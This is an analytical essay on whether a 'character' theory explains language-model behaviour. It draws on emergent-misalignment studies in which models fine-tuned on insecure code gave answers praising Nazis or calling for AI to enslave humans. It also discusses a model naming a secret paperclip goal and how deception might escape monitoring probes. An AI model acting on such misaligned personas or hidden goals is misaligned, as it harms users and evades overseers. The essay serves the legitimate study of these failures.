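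The concept of a character covers a wide range of observations. Models that learned to use archaic names for birds then claimed that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century. Another model was trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but saw no examples of it doing so. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model answered in German. Claude has written about what "our ancestors" ate, and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reply with words about hiding a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a standard goal of rogue machines in stories about AI.

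### The insecure-code experiment

The theory rests mainly on emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported it in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o (trained the finished model further on a small dataset) using 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model about other subjects. On a few selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, such as praising Nazis or saying that AI should enslave humans. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the selected questions.

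Evans describes two controls in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. The misalignment disappeared when the researchers removed the flaws from the code, and mostly disappeared when they kept the flaws but had the user ask for them, for example for a computer security class.

Marks and colleagues argue that someone who slips flaws into a trusting user's code is more likely to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic than competent and honest, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like that person. If the user asked for the flaws, supplying them is no evidence of malice. Evans adds an argument from simplicity. An assistant who sabotages Python code but is otherwise perfectly ethical would have a very strange personality that hardly ever appears in the pre-training text, so a generally bad character is more probable. He doesn't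 claim this is a full explanation, because networks can also learn narrow, almost memorised habits.

Emergent misalignment also occurs in models fine-tuned on data other than code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data, using 168 prompts on other subjects. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the time, respectively.

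### Understanding and knowledge

Some philosophers think that understanding consists in bringing many facts under one idea. Michael Friedman argued in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974) that science increases our understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we have to accept without explanation. For example, the kinetic theory of gases derives Boyle's law and Graham's law from the behaviour of molecules, so we no longer have to accept each law separately.

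The theory of characters seems to reduce the number of brute facts in the cases of flawed code, bird names and blazers. But each derivation also needs an assumption about people, and if we had to accept a new one for every fact, the number wouldn't fall. The reduction is real only where we already had independent reasons for the assumption. We already knew that people who used nineteenth-century bird names mostly lived in the nineteenth century, but we know much less about the character of people who write insecure code.

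In *Explanatory Unification* (1981), Philip Kitcher requires patterns of argument to be stringent, meaning that they must limit what we can derive with them. "God wants it to be so, and whatever God wants happens" would explain any fact, so it unifies nothing. A careless use of the theory of characters has the same form, because we could say of any behaviour that the Assistant is the sort of character who does this, and that the model does what the Assistant would do.

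To avoid this, researchers need to learn what a character is like from evidence other than the behaviour they want to explain. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the meaning of "persona" as still vague, and defines it as the traits, values and style that persist across documents from one speaker. With this definition, researchers could search the pre-training text for people who insert such flaws and check what else those people write.

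In "Understanding as Compression" (2019), Daniel Wilkenfeld argues that people understand something better if they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. "What sort of character would say this?" is a very short representation, but we draw on a lifetime's knowledge of other people to use it. Wilkenfeld can accept this because he is describing what a person understands, but it means that the brevity of the character theory is little evidence about how the network works.

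Catherine Elgin argues in *True Enough* (2017) that a theory can give understanding even if some of its central claims are false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, but it helps physicists understand real gases. Similarly, the concept of a character might be useful even if nothing inside a network corresponds to one. Marks and colleagues say they have found their model useful for years but are unsure how complete it is.

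Nobody can know something false, so if the theory of characters is only a useful falsehood, we can't know that GPT-4o praised Nazis because training had selected a malicious character. If the theory's predictions are reliable, we could still use them to learn what a model will do next. We already know from Betley and colleagues' experiment that training on flawed code can cause misalignment, and that knowledge doesn't depend on the concept of a character.

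### When an explanation only feels right

J. D. Trout warned in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* (2002) that the feeling of understanding an explanation is a poor sign that it is right. He attributed much of the feeling to overconfidence and to hindsight bias, people's tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that they could have predicted it.

Psychologists have measured how far people's preference for simple explanations can outweigh the evidence. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to imagine being doctors treating an alien with two symptoms. One disease always causes both symptoms, and two other diseases each cause one of them. When Lombrozo didn't say how common the diseases were, 96 per cent of the students found the single disease the most satisfying explanation.

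In another experiment, she told 144 students how many aliens had each disease, using eight different sets of numbers. In the most extreme set, 50 aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If those two are independent, about 504 aliens have both, so having the two diseases is about ten times as probable as having the single one. Yet 39 per cent of the students who saw these numbers chose the single disease. Across all eight sets, the students responded to the numbers about as strongly as they should have, but they answered as if they had started out thinking the simpler explanation was about four times as probable. Most of them could do the multiplication when asked to in a separate question.

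Lombrozo then showed 108 students pictures of healthy and sick aliens instead of giving them numbers. Some saw a planet where having two diseases together was twice as probable as having the single disease, which affected about 7 per cent of aliens. Those who still chose the single disease as the explanation estimated on average that 19 per cent of aliens had it, while those who chose two diseases estimated 8 per cent. Lombrozo concludes that committing to the simple explanation probably distorted their estimates.

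The preference mostly disappeared when she made the comparison explicit. With one set of numbers, 61 per cent had chosen the single disease. When she added that about 73 aliens had both of the other diseases, only 17 per cent did. When she changed only the question, asking for the most likely explanation instead of the most satisfying one, 46 per cent still chose the single disease.

The participants were students judging imaginary diseases, not researchers judging language models. But *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, found that people preferred the simpler explanation most strongly when choosing between one cause and two causes for two independent effects. The theory of characters likewise offers one cause for many effects. The study also measures simplicity by the number of unexplained causes, which is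 close to Friedman's count of brute facts. People may therefore feel that they understand in Friedman's sense even when the explanation is improbable. Giving participants explicit probabilities corrected the mistake in Lombrozo's last experiment, but nobody has such probabilities for characters.

### Labels, derivations and predictions

A concept can relate to a fact in three ways. It may only label the fact, as when someone says a model expresses panic because its character is anxious, but knows about the anxiety only from the panic. The fact may follow from the concept given added assumptions. Or someone may have derived the fact from the concept before anyone observed it, which rules out hindsight.

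Experts did not foresee the insecure-code result. Evans told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theory or argument that had predicted it. The commentary *On Emergent Misalignment* recounts that some people on Twitter said after publication that everyone had expected it. Evans replied that his team had surveyed researchers who didn't know the result, and they had not expected it. The survey was small, but the idea that language models simulate characters had been around since at least 2022, so its supporters had time to predict the result.

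| Fact | Relation to the concept | Added assumption or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed code leads to misaligned answers | Follows with an assumption | Such code is a sign of malice more than of carelessness |
| Old bird names lead to nineteenth-century answers | Follows with an assumption | People who used these names lived then |
| Misalignment mostly disappears if the user asks for flaws | Follows with an assumption | Doing as asked is no sign of malice |
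| A model told that Pangolin speaks German does so | Follows with an assumption | Statements about a character change how the model plays it |
| A secret goal turns out to be paperclips | Follows with an assumption | The Assistant borrows from fictional AIs |
| Models express emotions and describe themselves as human | Mostly a label | Any model that imitates human text might do this |
| Models contradict themselves about 3 + 5 | Mostly a label | The model plays its character badly |
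| Text about bad AIs leads to a worse Assistant | Close to a prediction | See below |

The last row refers to a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, who added descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the pre-training text and got a worse-behaved assistant after post-training. Descriptions of well-behaved AIs had the opposite effect, and Marks and colleagues recommend adding these. In the comments on *The Persona Selection Model*, one of them says they finished their original draft before Tice and colleagues' paper came out, but that draft wasn't public. Also, even without a detailed theory of characters, we might expect a model that reads more about bad AIs to imitate them.

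The sharpest objection to the evidence comes from a reader in the same comments, who argued that supporters could have explained the result equally well if the insecure-code experiment had found nothing. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so supporters could have said the theory predicted a careless but well-meaning assistant.

The disagreement depends on probabilities that nobody has measured. Suppose the network initially assigns a careless Assistant a hundred times the probability of a malicious one. Suppose also that a malicious programmer would write a given flaw with probability 0.5 and a careless one with probability 0.2. Each example then multiplies the odds of malice by 2.5, and after ten examples malice is about 95 times as probable as carelessness. Swapping the two probabilities makes malice extremely improbable instead. With 6,000 examples,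 either choice would make one character almost certain, yet GPT-4o still gave mostly aligned answers. A supporter of the character explanation has to add that each example counts for much less, or that malicious characters often answer politely.

The co-author replied that the training data don't look like ordinary carelessness. He estimated that about a sixth of the examples include an unrequested command that gives every user full access to a file. He also said that he wouldn't have counted a null result as strong evidence against the theory, but would never have counted it in favour. This position is consistent. Suppose emergent misalignment had a probability of 0.3 under the theory and 0.05 otherwise. Observing it would multiply the theory's odds by 6, whereas a null result would have lowered them by only about a quarter. But someone who chooses the 0.3 after seeing the result may be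 showing the hindsight bias that Trout describes.

The objection is weaker for the bird names, as the reader conceded, because it is hard to see how anyone could have claimed that old names should make a model sound more modern.

### Changing the prompt and steering the character

Evans describes the control in which the user asks for flawed code as a way to find out what in the data caused the misalignment, rather than as a test of the theory. Later in 2025, other researchers developed the control into a training method called inoculation prompting, in which the prompt presents the bad behaviour as acceptable. They could expect this to work because of the earlier control, whether or not they believed in characters.

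The simple version of the theory also doesn't predict one of the method's results. Qureshi, who conducted the interview for 80,000 Hours, reports in a summary of it that models trained with an innocent explanation looked almost entirely aligned in ordinary tests, but that the misalignment often returned when prompts resembled the training data. If the explanation had removed all evidence of malice, there should have been no malicious character to return. Marks and colleagues can answer that training leaves a distribution over characters, and that the context affects which one appears. The theory then fits the result, but it would also have fit if the misalignment had not returned.

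Researchers have also looked for the character inside the network. Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used sparse autoencoders to compare a model's activity before and after fine-tuning, and found several features that they describe as misaligned personas. The "toxic persona" feature had the largest effect on misaligned behaviour, which increased when they added the feature and fell when they removed it. They found this feature by searching, not by using the theory to predict which direction to steer. Many other theories would also predict some direction that controls bad behaviour.

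Marks and colleagues highlight a more telling detail, that the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. We should expect this if fine-tuning reuses characters the network had already learned, but not if it creates misalignment from scratch. The feature descriptions need some caution, since Heap and colleagues found that autoencoder features can get good descriptions even in random networks, but the steering results don't depend on those descriptions.

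*The Assistant Axis* (2026) maps characters by recording a model's activity while it plays each one. According to Marks and colleagues, the Assistant lies at one end of an axis, near helpful professionals, and the same axis exists before post-training. This also suggests that post-training reuses existing features rather than learning new ones from scratch. But they warn that reused features may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is.

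*Whether, Not Which* (2026) claimed to confirm the theory after Marks and colleagues published it. Its main evidence is that researchers can detect emotional content in the activity of both pre-trained and post-trained models. But keeping track of emotion would help any network predict human text, so this evidence hardly distinguishes the theory from its rivals. Marks and colleagues list working out and testing the theory's predictions as future work.

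### Rival explanations

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes the safe behaviour that post-training had added. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features become weaker when a model becomes misaligned, and that strengthening them again can realign it. This finding fits erosion and the theory of characters equally well, since selecting a worse character also means moving away from a better one.

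Two other results count against the explanation that fine-tuning erodes safe behaviour. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause misalignment, so misalignment can't be an effect of fine-tuning in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also reports misalignment in models without safety training, which had little safe behaviour to lose.

Costa and Vicente, in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that fine-tuning damages the network's ability to play distinct and consistent characters. They measure this by having models answer a moral questionnaire while playing different people. A misaligned model should still play a priest and a gangster convincingly if training only selects a different default character, but its answers should become erratic or hard to tell apart if the ability has collapsed. In favour of selection, Wang et al. found that a few hundred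 harmless examples restore alignment, which suggests that the ability to play a good assistant survives. But this may mean only that networks relearn quickly.

Harmless data can also produce misalignment. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in research that describes models in human terms, reports on two models fine-tuned on harmless preferences, one for aesthetic taste and one for toilet humour. The first model's coherent answers were misaligned 5.88 per cent of the time and the second's 4.52 per cent, compared with 4.01 per cent in another study that used misaligned code. The comparison is rough because the experiments differed, and all three figures are far below GPT-4o's 20 per cent. A defender of the concept of a character could say that people with odd tastes also tend to be provocative, but the training may simply have damaged the model, since nearly a quarter of the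 answers in the aesthetic experiment were incoherent.

If fine-tuning selected a single evil character, different kinds of bad behaviour should usually increase together. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight behaviours in eight models, each fine-tuned on thirteen datasets. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways, and low overall rates could hide large changes in one behaviour. The study trained each model on each dataset only once, so some of the differences may be chance. Marks and colleagues never claimed that there is only one bad character, and different data could select different ones. To test that explanation, they would have to predict before training which behaviours each dataset will increase.

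On other rival views, models do play characters, but this doesn't explain everything about their behaviour. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has its own goals and the Assistant is only a mask. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities between these two.

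An experiment by Marks and colleagues illustrates how hard it is to choose between explanations of a model's behaviour. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to decide between a task the model likes and one it dislikes, and asked it to continue the user's words. In one version, where heads meant the preferred task, it wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. The pre-trained network usually gave both outcomes about equal probability. Because the model was writing as the user and not as the Assistant, the result counts against the view that post-trained models purely predict text. But Marks and colleagues offer three possible explanations: the network itself has acquired preferences, it predicts stories in which events favour the Assistant, or the Assistant's traits affect how it writes other characters.

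The concept of a character may be testable in cases of deception. A model trained to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics could play a character who knows the results and lies, or switch to one whose knowledge stops in 2020, in which case no character is lying. A reader of the post suggested training a probe to recognise the first kind of deception and checking whether it also detects the second. If it doesn't, developers who monitor only the Assistant's honesty could miss deception that arises from the choice of character.
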